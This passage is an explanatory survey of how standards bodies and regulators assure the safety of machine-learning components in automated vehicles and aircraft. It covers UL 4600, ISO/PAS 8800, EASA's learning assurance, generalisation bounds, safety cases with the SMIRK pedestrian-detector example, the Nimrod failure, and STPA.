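Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards body, took the third approach. It published UL 4600 on 1 April 2020, after a project that grew out of conversations following an event in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that the document ran to 281 pages and that a panel of 31 experts approved it. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told the magazine that UL 4600 standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

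UL 4600 requires a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe to deploy. These must cover everything that contributes to the vehicle's safety, not only the vehicle itself. Most of the document is a list of matters for the company to consider, graded from mandatory to recommended. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and pieces of black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. A company can leave out items that do not apply to its vehicle. The list is meant to stop it from overlooking something important, such as a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

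UL 4600 sets no performance criteria or acceptable level of risk, and does not cover road testing, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes it. The industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, so a required sensor or test score might soon have been out of date. Companies can choose any design, but they have to follow the standard's rules when they explain why it is safe.

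Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) answered the complaint that a standard was premature and would lock in old technology. Koopman replied that UL 4600 required no particular technology and that the publisher expected to update it every year or two. Koopman also addressed whether it replaced ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, describing it as a framework into which such standards fit. Companies can use results from applying those standards as evidence, but UL 4600 does not require them to use any particular standard.

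The reply about lock-in is convincing, but the standard's arrangements for checking the safety case are easier to criticise. An independent assessor must review the case but can be an employee of the company, although Koopman encouraged companies to hire an outsider. At a company with a safety culture like Uber's in early 2018, an employee might have found it hard to stop a test programme. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team make the detailed technical assessment. The company need not show the case to anyone outside, and the public may never learn whether the company conforms to the standard.

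UL 4600 also does not set an acceptable level of risk. Two companies could produce complete, well-organised arguments for very different accident rates, and the standard would not determine which rate was good enough. A regulator that relied on it would have to set that limit itself. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would do this for automated trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement, it would require manufacturers to present a safety case showing that a truck is at least as safe as one without automated driving.

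Companies have used UL 4600 more as guidance than for certification. UL Standards & Engagement cites Waymo and the self-driving truck company Aurora as examples. Both refer to the standard in their published accounts of how they argue that their vehicles are safe.

### The rules in 2026

Newer documents combine the three approaches. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions across all industries. It classifies each use of AI by its role in the system and by how well existing safety standards suit the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, no such set of methods is available yet.

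ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for cases in which an AI system works as designed but performs too poorly. It also covers some uses that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as AI that adjusts an engine's performance. It includes subjects that Salay and Czarnecki had wanted ISO 26262 to cover, such as safety requirements for supervised learning and requirements for data, and it addresses re-approval after retraining.

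ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to build its own assurance argument, and gives principles and examples to help. It states that AI has too many applications and is changing too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. With this approach, ISO adopted much of the reasoning behind UL 4600 while keeping its own standards as the foundation.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue before the industry is ready for a full standard. ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026. Methods that are good on paper may still not lead to safe products. In *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi reported that, in their experience, many AI systems for driver assistance that looked sound in theory had shown serious safety flaws in practice.

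Governments have also moved towards safety arguments. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, which is a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had recommended that Uber finish setting up such a system.

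Regulation 185, one of the two regulations adopted in June, provides for formal approval of vehicles, so a manufacturer cannot rely only on a reviewer of its own choosing. It applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations received the text on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of being notified (United Nations, 2026). The United States does not belong to the agreement behind Regulation 185. The other regulation is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law.

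The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but saw them as the start of a framework that would need refinement. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it warned against treating the rules as "definitive validation" of the technology.

### Do the new rules fit end-to-end driving?

The early proposals assumed that engineers would divide the driving task into separate components, but some companies now train one network to do most or all of it. Tesla moved its supervised driver-assistance software to an end-to-end network in 2024, and the British company Wayve develops similar systems for car makers. Salay and Czarnecki had excluded this design from their adaptation of ISO 26262. Their decision gate would be hard to apply to it, because a single network also performs functions programmers could have specified.

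ISO 21448 fits better, since engineers can test the whole car in a scenario without knowing how the software works inside. When they find a dangerous scenario and the software has separate components, they may be able to trace the problem to the detector or the planner and repair that part. A single network is harder to fix, because they may have to retrain all of it and then recheck the scenarios that used to be safe.

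UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 also allow end-to-end driving. ISO does not restrict ISO/PAS 8800 to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, and the document includes an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. But ISO notes that it does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A company with an end-to-end system can therefore follow both documents, but would have less evidence about individual parts to support its safety argument. It would have to rely more on driving tests, despite their statistical limits, and on monitors outside the network. An authority applying the UN regulation would have to judge whether that was enough.

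The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded separate classifications, predicted paths and plans. A network that produced only steering and braking commands would have left investigators much less to examine, although developers can also train a network to report what it detects. But Uber's software lost track of the woman because of a hand-written rule for passing information between components. An end-to-end network might have learned to use her earlier positions without such a rule, but assessors would have needed tests to confirm that it did.

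## What did aviation authorities and standards bodies propose?

Aviation authorities had to decide what evidence they would accept for learned components before any could enter service. EASA's main proposal was learning assurance, a set of controls on a model's data, training and testing. The FAA preferred to decide what evidence to require one product at a time. Neither approach yet covers functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

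EASA developed its proposal with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software using neural networks. Their first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020, and its main example was a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. EASA called the resulting report a first major step in defining learning assurance. A second project, on a system that spots other aircraft, ended in 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of both projects.

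### The W-shaped process

EASA accepted that its usual methods, in which developers refine requirements until programmers can implement them, could not handle the parts of a design that depend on learning. Learning assurance is the planned work that justifies confidence in those parts. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. They must also give sufficient guarantees that the model generalises, meaning that it performs well on new inputs, and that it is robust to disturbances such as sensor noise.

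The process keeps the top of the V-model, where engineers set requirements for the whole system and later test it against them. Below that, the V becomes a W. Developers first prepare data, train a model and test it on their own computers. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again.

| Stage | What developers produce | Conventional evidence it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
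| Data requirements | Rules for the content, accuracy and origin of the data | Detailed software requirements |
| Data management | Separate data sets, traceable to their sources | Links from code to requirements |
| Training | A record of the choices that shaped the model | Reviews of design and code |
| Model verification | Error rates and robustness results on unseen data | Tests of small units of code |
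| Implementation | Evidence that conversion did not change the model's behaviour | Checks that the compiled program matches the source code |
| Checks on the deployed model | Repeated tests on the aircraft's computer and an independent review of the data | Structural coverage analysis |

These are partial replacements. In its December 2021 *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, EASA turned the stages into 39 objectives and acknowledged that the methods were unfinished in several places.

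**Data requirements.** For the landing system, the team would first define the operating domain, such as daytime approaches to paved runways from a certain range of distances and angles. It would then specify how accurately people must mark the runway in each image, what resolution the images need and how well they must cover the domain. As with the pedestrian detector, meeting these requirements does not guarantee a good network.

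**Data management.** The team divides its data into three independent sets: a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to choose between candidate models, and a test set to evaluate the chosen one. It also keeps records tracing each set to its original sources. If the network misjudges runways at dusk, an investigator might discover from these records that all the dusk images came from one airport.

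EASA suggested checking a dataset's completeness by dividing the operating domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. Dividing six conditions, such as distance, height and visibility, into ten ranges each produces a million boxes, and ten conditions produce ten billion. EASA recognised that the method might not scale.

The data must also be representative, with conditions appearing in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of altitudes or times of day with the expected one. They are less useful for images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA pointed to a Daedalean proposal for a separate function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the operating domain. Engineers would check that this probability is high for suitable data and low for unsuitable data. If the function is a neural network, they would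 also need a reason to trust it.

For training, developers record the type of model, the learning algorithm, the starting weights and the loss function, including how the loss relates to the safety measures. They must also show that training is reproducible. Assessors therefore review the developers' choices instead of the trained weights. A model that is too simple will miss the pattern in the data, while one that is too flexible may change greatly when the training sample changes. Developers can measure this sensitivity by training repeatedly on randomly redrawn samples and comparing the results.

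During model verification, the team runs the model on the test set for the first time. It adds sensor noise, tries difficult conditions such as snow and fog, and looks for inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also studies how much the model would change if some training examples were replaced or mislabelled. EASA considered formal proof promising for this step but noted that the available methods covered only small changes to particular inputs.

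If the model does badly and the team retrains it in response, the test set may no longer count as unseen. The team may then need to collect a new one to show that the next version is better. Having to do this after each failure makes honest testing expensive.

**Implementation.** An aircraft's computer usually has less capacity than the computers used to train the model, so developers may remove some of the model's connections or store its weights with fewer digits. EASA's guidance requires them to treat any optimisation that could change the model's behaviour as part of the learning process, so that later tests cover it. Existing software rules apply to the program that runs the model. The hardware rules are harder to apply to graphics processors, because calculations running at the same time can interfere with each other in complex ways.

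The team repeats the performance and robustness tests on the deployed model, first on the aircraft's hardware and then with the real sensors and neighbouring systems. Independent reviewers check whether the team identified the operating domain correctly, whether the data represent it and whether the model met the promised guarantees. EASA expected it might require this review only for more critical applications. The review can expose missing kinds of data, much as structural coverage exposes code that no requirement explains, but it is less clear when the review is complete.

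### What a million test images can show

One of EASA's objectives calls for quantifiable generalisation guarantees. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than it did in development. The simplest version uses a test set that played no part in training:

E_out ≤ E_test + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n)).

E_out is the model's true error rate on inputs from the operating domain, and E_test is the share of test samples it gets wrong. The number of test samples is n, and δ is the accepted probability that an unlucky test set will make the bound false. The formula assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

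Suppose the landing network misplaces the runway in 1,000 of a million test images, so its measured error rate is 0.1%. With δ = 0.05, the added margin is

√(3.00 ÷ 2,000,000) ≈ 0.0012.

The team can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most about 0.22%. The margin depends on the size of the test set, so the same calculation works for a network of any size.

This bound is crude when errors are rare. If the network gets all n images right, the zero-failure rule gives a much better limit of 3 ÷ n, which is three errors per million images when n is one million. That is still far from aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so at that error rate the network would make about one mistake every nine hours.

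An error on a single image does not necessarily endanger the aircraft, so the two figures measure different things. Cima and colleagues combined the network with conventional tracking, which compares successive images, and with a monitor that checks whether each input resembles the data used in development. These safeguards can prevent many errors from reaching the pilot or the flight controls. But errors tend to occur on several images in a row, as with the pedestrians missed in fog. The system's safety depends on how often this happens, which a test set of separate images does not measure.

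Other bounds use the training data and so do not need a separate test set. EASA gave one based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. For models that answer yes or no, it is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. If d is the VC dimension and n is now the number of training samples, the gap between the true error rate and the training error rate is less than

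√((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n).

One ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. For a model family with a VC dimension of 13,000 and a million training images, the generalization bound allows the true error rate to be up to 26 percentage points higher than the training error rate. With a VC dimension of a million, it allows a gap of 83 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. EASA acknowledged that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data, and accepted bounds from a large test set as an alternative in the meantime.

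### How much the 2021 documents would allow

EASA's 2021 guidance covered only Level 1 AI, which assists a person. It did not cover Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team, or Level 3, which is more autonomous. EASA said it would not accept systems that keep learning in service. It also expected to exclude learned components from items at the two highest software levels, A and B, until it had more experience. Developers could not avoid this restriction by giving an item inside the learned component a lower level than the component as a whole.

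In 2019 the engineering society SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, created a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning. In April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. It concluded that conventional development assurance was not sufficient on its own, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The committee was concerned about traceability, explainability, and connecting learned components to conventional ones. Engineers describe a model's performance in probabilities, but the software that receives its output may have been written to assume the output is correct.

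The French white paper by Delseny and colleagues reached compatible findings that year, according to Cima and colleagues. It grouped the difficulties into seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability. EASA drew on it for data sampling methods and an account of who needs explanations of a model. An accident investigator, for example, needs different information from a pilot who has a few seconds to decide whether to follow the model's advice.

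Dmitriev and colleagues were more optimistic about the existing standards. In 2022 they argued that a learned system of low criticality could meet every applicable objective if its developers followed certain restrictions, such as freezing the weights. DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A but only 26 at Level D, the lowest level with any. Level D omits most of the objectives that are difficult for neural networks, including structural coverage and a review of the code against detailed requirements. Companies could therefore start with low-criticality systems, but the result does not show that the same rules would work where failures are more serious.

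### The Overarching Properties

In the United States, the FAA and NASA had been working with industry on a more general alternative to detailed software objectives. It would let applicants choose their own methods if they could show that the finished product had three Overarching Properties.

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
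- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

None of these mentions code, so they apply to a neural network as readily as to a conventional program. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) considers them for airborne machine learning. For the landing network, an applicant might support correctness with test results and limits on where pilots may use the system, and innocuity with a monitor that rejects implausible runway positions.

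The properties remove the demand for evidence that applicants cannot produce for a network, but the underlying difficulties remain. To show intent, the applicant still needs a complete definition of the right behaviour, which many perception tasks lack. Innocuity is also hard to show, because nobody can separate the weights a task requires from the rest of the network's weights.

Researchers have drafted an argument of this kind for a neural network in a runway alignment system. They specified the foreseeable operating conditions, the training activities and the evidence for each premise, but said the approach needed more work to cover different levels of criticality and autonomy. In 2024, NASA published a report that collected the kinds of evidence an applicant might need for a learned component, mainly for networks that developers train before service and then leave unchanged.

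### Does a good process show that the model is good?

The most important disagreement between the authorities concerns the SAE and EUROCAE committee's draft standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft has its own W-shaped process and uses learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts more emphasis on how developers build a model than on evaluating the model they deploy.

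The FAA has told companies to expect requirements on the model itself, including its precision, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its results and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA also wants evidence about how the model behaves outside its operating domain and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Two teams could follow the same process with the same data and still produce networks that make different mistakes. Their process records might be equally good, and only measuring the networks would show which was safer. This supports the FAA's concern. DO-178C also controls the process, but it has a long safety record, which the new objectives lack.

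Measurements of the finished model are not enough either. A test score is useful only if the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter and the developers did not train on them. An assessor cannot check either condition by examining the network and has to rely on records of how the team collected and handled the data.

The two positions partly overlap, since EASA's objectives already include error rates, robustness tests and checks on the deployed model. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, also describes the committee's draft as performance-based. The harder disagreement is about how much good measured performance can make up for a weak process, or a strong process for poor measured performance. Unless a common standard settles this, companies might have to prepare different evidence for each authority.

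*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of regulatory guidance on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. If an objective calls for representative data, for example, the company has to decide which statistical test to use and what result is good enough, so two competent assessors could reach different answers.

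EASA had commissioned research on this problem through the two-year Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), carried out by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA described the project's purpose as finding concrete ways to comply with the learning assurance objectives. The project studied how to assess data sets, quantify generalisation and test robustness. Its final report gave developers methods to choose from, but not the agreed pass marks an authority would need to apply the same standard to every applicant.

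### Approvals and rules by late 2026

A Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude is the clearest example of progress with a particular product. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins classified the function as Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded this in an approved issue paper, a document the FAA uses for questions its existing rules do not cover.

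Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, presented this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. The issue paper is weaker evidence than that, because it approves a way of showing compliance but does not certify the product. The function is also an unusually favourable case because, like the fuel gauge and the ACAS Xu networks, it has a conventional algorithm that can supply reference answers. An authority could learn little from success here about a camera system that has to recognise runways.

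In Europe, EASA has been handling early applications through special conditions and other project-specific documents. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA displayed ten AI systems at a conference in Cologne (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). One helps pilots compare options, another analyses safety reports and a third helps engineers with certification work; none of the three takes control of an aircraft.

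EASA has expanded its guidance faster than the range of functions it is ready to approve. Its second concept paper, issued in March 2024, added Level 2 AI. In June 2026 it released a draft of the third, which covers Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and logic). Level 3 includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA accepted comments until 12 August and described the draft as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

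These papers are guidance, so EASA is also writing regulations. It published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal was limited to Level 1 and Level 2 AI, according to the announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. It covered supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

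ED-324/ARP6983 is also unfinished, more than seven years after the committee began work. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, when the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The planned first edition covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and only for functions that the hazard analysis assigns to Level C or lower. Committee members, who include representatives of the authorities, have not agreed on initial guidance for the higher levels, A and B. EUROCAE plans to publish worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning by mid-2027.

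## Could a written safety argument replace compliance with rules?

While standards for machine learning remain unfinished, a company with a new kind of system could instead write a safety case, which is an argument that the system is acceptably safe. UL 4600 takes this approach for automated vehicles. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases as early as 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

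### How a safety case works

A safety case starts from a claim, which is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is something engineers have observed or recorded, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and the context is the set of conditions in which the claim should hold.

Engineers might claim that the radar braking program commands the brakes within a tenth of a second of a valid short-gap reading. Their evidence would be a set of timing tests, and their argument would be that the tests included the slowest route through the program. The context would be the computer fitted to the car.

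A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. If the engineers ran the tests on a faster computer than the car's, the results don't support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call this an undercutting defeater in *Assurance 2.0*. A log from a test car showing a command that took half a second would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false.

A full safety case is a tree in which the top claim rests on smaller claims, and these rest on others, until each branch ends in evidence. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) explained in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that this evidence can come from the design, the development process, earlier experience, tests or formal analysis.

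### Why adaptive systems seemed to need one

In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), Rushby argued that standards such as DO-178B work well in slow-moving fields, where their writers can learn from earlier systems, but less well where new designs appear faster than anyone can gather experience with the old ones. Flight controllers that learn during flight were one example.

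Standards usually list the evidence a company must produce but leave the claims and arguments unstated. As Rushby (2009) pointed out in the slides for a talk on the paper, this makes it hard to tell whether unfamiliar evidence serves the same purpose as the evidence listed. In a safety case, the company states the purpose of its evidence. Its engineers can also concentrate on the hazards the learning controller might cause and how the aircraft would contain them, without showing that the neural network is "correct".

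Rushby showed how software could check part of such an argument. In a self-checking pair, two computers make the same calculation, and a checker signals a fault if their outputs differ. The claim is that the pair either signals a fault or sends the right command. Rushby described the design in an abstract model and ran an automatic solver, which kept finding ways for the claim to fail until the model included three assumptions:

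- If both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If they receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If they receive the same input, it is the correct one.

Engineers then know what else they need evidence for. A shared power supply, for example, could cause both computers to fail in the same way, making the first assumption false.

Rushby also proposed monitoring these assumptions in flight. The aircraft would switch to its learning controller only when an assumption behind the safety of its normal controller no longer held. A needless switch could be dangerous, so the monitor would have to be extremely reliable. In 1997, the displays on an American Airlines Airbus A300 reset because the software treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover. Rushby thought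 the most likely flaw in such a monitor was a mistake in the safety case, which would make the monitor check the wrong things.

### From neural-network criteria to AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York had already tried to work out what a safety case for a neural network should contain. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly proposed four criteria: the network should have learned the intended function, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faults in its inputs, and never produce a hazardous output. They later worked on networks whose behaviour engineers could read as rules and keep within fixed bounds. This approach suited engine control, where the inputs are a few measured quantities, but nobody could write such bounds for a camera image.

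Simon Burton, Lydia Gauerhof and Christian Heinzemann of Bosch addressed the camera problem in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017). They accepted that a detector would make mistakes and set out an argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. The argument depended on several claims, including that the training data reflected the operating domain, that the detector coped with distribution shift, and that it performed evenly across critical situations. The paper outlined what a company would have to show, but much of the evidence did not yet exist.

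The York researchers turned such outlines into a procedure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument template with its own evidence.

| Stage | What the team has to justify | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Within 50 metres of a crossing, locate the pedestrians on or near it |
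| 2. Safety requirements | The translation of those requirements into measurable ones | Detect people in the area with at least 93% accuracy, whatever their pose |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Use images taken from the height and angle of the car's own camera |
| 4. Model learning | The choice of model, settings and training method | If the model does badly in bright sunlight, collect more such images |
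| 5. Verification | That the model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen | Add the kind of blur that dirt on the lens would cause |
| 6. Deployment | That the whole system stays safe when the model is wrong or conditions change | Return control to the driver if the light becomes too poor |

AMLAS has stages similar to those in EASA's learning assurance, but it starts from the hazards of a particular system and requires reasons for each choice. Hawkins and colleagues wanted the people who collect the verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model. Those people must also hide the data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the particular failures it reveals without fixing the general weakness.

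AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly supervised learning that finishes before use. A team using it takes the system's safety requirements and acceptable level of risk from elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues told readers not to use AMLAS in isolation from other standards, so they did not offer it as a complete replacement for rules.

### A small argument for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage", which includes a second neural network, then rejects detections that look unlike the training data. The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car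 brakes hard for something that is not a person.

In shortened form, the argument's top claim is that the detector is safe enough for its part in emergency braking. The claim applies to a simulated country road in clear daylight, with a car travelling at up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakest step:** a detector that meets the numerical requirements is safe enough | Expert review of the requirements, and simulated encounters | The limits are mostly averages over many images |
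| The data represent the operating domain | 4,928 simulated scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances | They contain only eight human figures |
| The detector meets the requirements on unseen data | With the cage, it missed pedestrians in 3.2% of images within 50 metres; the limit was 7% | It missed partly hidden people in 22% of images |
| The rest of the system copes with the detector's errors | The cage rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the verification data | It also rejected some real people |

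Borg and colleagues took the 93% accuracy requirement from an example in AMLAS instead of deriving it from an acceptable accident rate. They then checked in feasibility and system tests that it worked for SMIRK. The argument therefore has a gap between showing that the detector meets its limits and showing that it is safe enough.

Their own results show why this gap matters. The detector missed pedestrians within 50 metres in 165 verification images without the cage and in 2,927 with it. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The training data contained nobody dressed like that, which may be why the cage rejected those images. The verification data had three human figures in nearly equal numbers, so the system missed the worker in about 9% of his close images. That is above the 7% limit, although the average across all three figures was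 well below it.

Despite these misses, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated encounters in the system tests, some of which included the worker. It avoided a collision in 23, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The tests are useful evidence about the whole system, but 25 encounters are too few to show that a dangerous run of misses is rare. The claim about the data would also be much weaker on a real road, because real people and backgrounds vary far more than eight figures in a simulator.

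### Paperwork without safety

A company that follows DO-178B has to meet at least a minimum standard of work, but a safety case can be persuasive and wrong. Rushby acknowledged in 2009 that large arguments could look plausible and still contain flaws, and reported that the software engineer John Knight had found flaws in several example cases. SMIRK's safety case also contains a flaw. Its written requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive images in at most 1% of sequences, but the team's test tables use a limit of 3%. The final system's result on the verification data was 2.3%, so it passed the test but broke the written requirement.

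The loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft is the best-known example of a failed safety case. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet with the Ministry of Defence, and the work had ended only the year before. In 2009, an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct, and that careful work would have prevented the loss. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

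Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the change.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a more basic criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports them and overlook the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. She thought it was better to look for ways the system could cause harm, as engineers do in a hazard analysis. She also objected that there was little evidence safety cases worked.

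The Nimrod safety case supports the point about bias, since its engineers began with the conclusion they were supposed to test. It is weaker evidence for going back to fixed rules, because people can also treat a list of required documents as a formality, and a standard written before a new hazard appears may not mention it.

### Leveson's alternative

Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. For each command, they look for four ways it could become unsafe, then work out what could cause each one.

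For SMIRK's braking command, the analysis might begin like this:

| Unsafe command | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car does not brake for a road worker | The safety cage rejects a correct detection |
| Given when not needed | The car brakes for a traffic cone with a lorry close behind | The detector mistakes the cone for a person |
| Given too early or too late | The car brakes when it can no longer stop in time | The pedestrian was hidden until the last moment |
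| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car releases the brakes while the person is still in the road | The software treats one missed detection as an empty road |

Engineers working through the first row find the problem with the construction worker before they have any test results, because they have to consider how each part could block a necessary command. The control structure can also include people and organisations, such as a driver who might stop watching the road or a manager who might release a retrained detector without repeating the old tests. An STPA of Uber's test programme would have covered the supervision of its operators as well as the software's delay in braking.

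STPA does not show how often a neural network will fail to detect a person, so engineers still need to run tests and decide how much risk to accept. They also need to make a convincing argument to a regulator that they controlled the causes they found. STPA is therefore better at identifying doubts about safety than at resolving them, and engineers can use its results in a safety case.

### Making the doubts explicit

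Bloomfield and Rushby agreed that confirmation bias was a natural concern. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence against it, but they usually see a safety case only occasionally and near the end of the project. Bloomfield and Rushby's revised method, Assurance 2.0, has the team look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, from the beginning. The team records each doubt and either answers it, changes the system, or knowingly accepts any doubt that remains.

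Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, so that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. The four claims about SMIRK guarantee the larger one only with a fifth claim, that the four cover every way the detector could be unsafe. That claim needs its own evidence, and an STPA could provide some of it.

The evidence must also help to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure of its strength is

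(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a safe detector has a 95% chance of passing a test in a simulator, and an unsafe one has an 80% chance. The strength is 0.15 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.09, so a pass says little. If a harder test cut the unsafe detector's chance to 10%, the strength would be 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements, but thinking about P(e | not c) makes engineers consider how a dangerous system could produce the same result.

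A separate team can go further and write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For SMIRK, such a team might have checked which type of pedestrian had the worst results and found that it was the construction worker.

Small doubts about individual claims can add up. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each bottom claim, so 20 claims at 95% give only 36%. More elaborate calculations have not been reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples the methods' inventors had used and showed that all 12 could give implausible answers.

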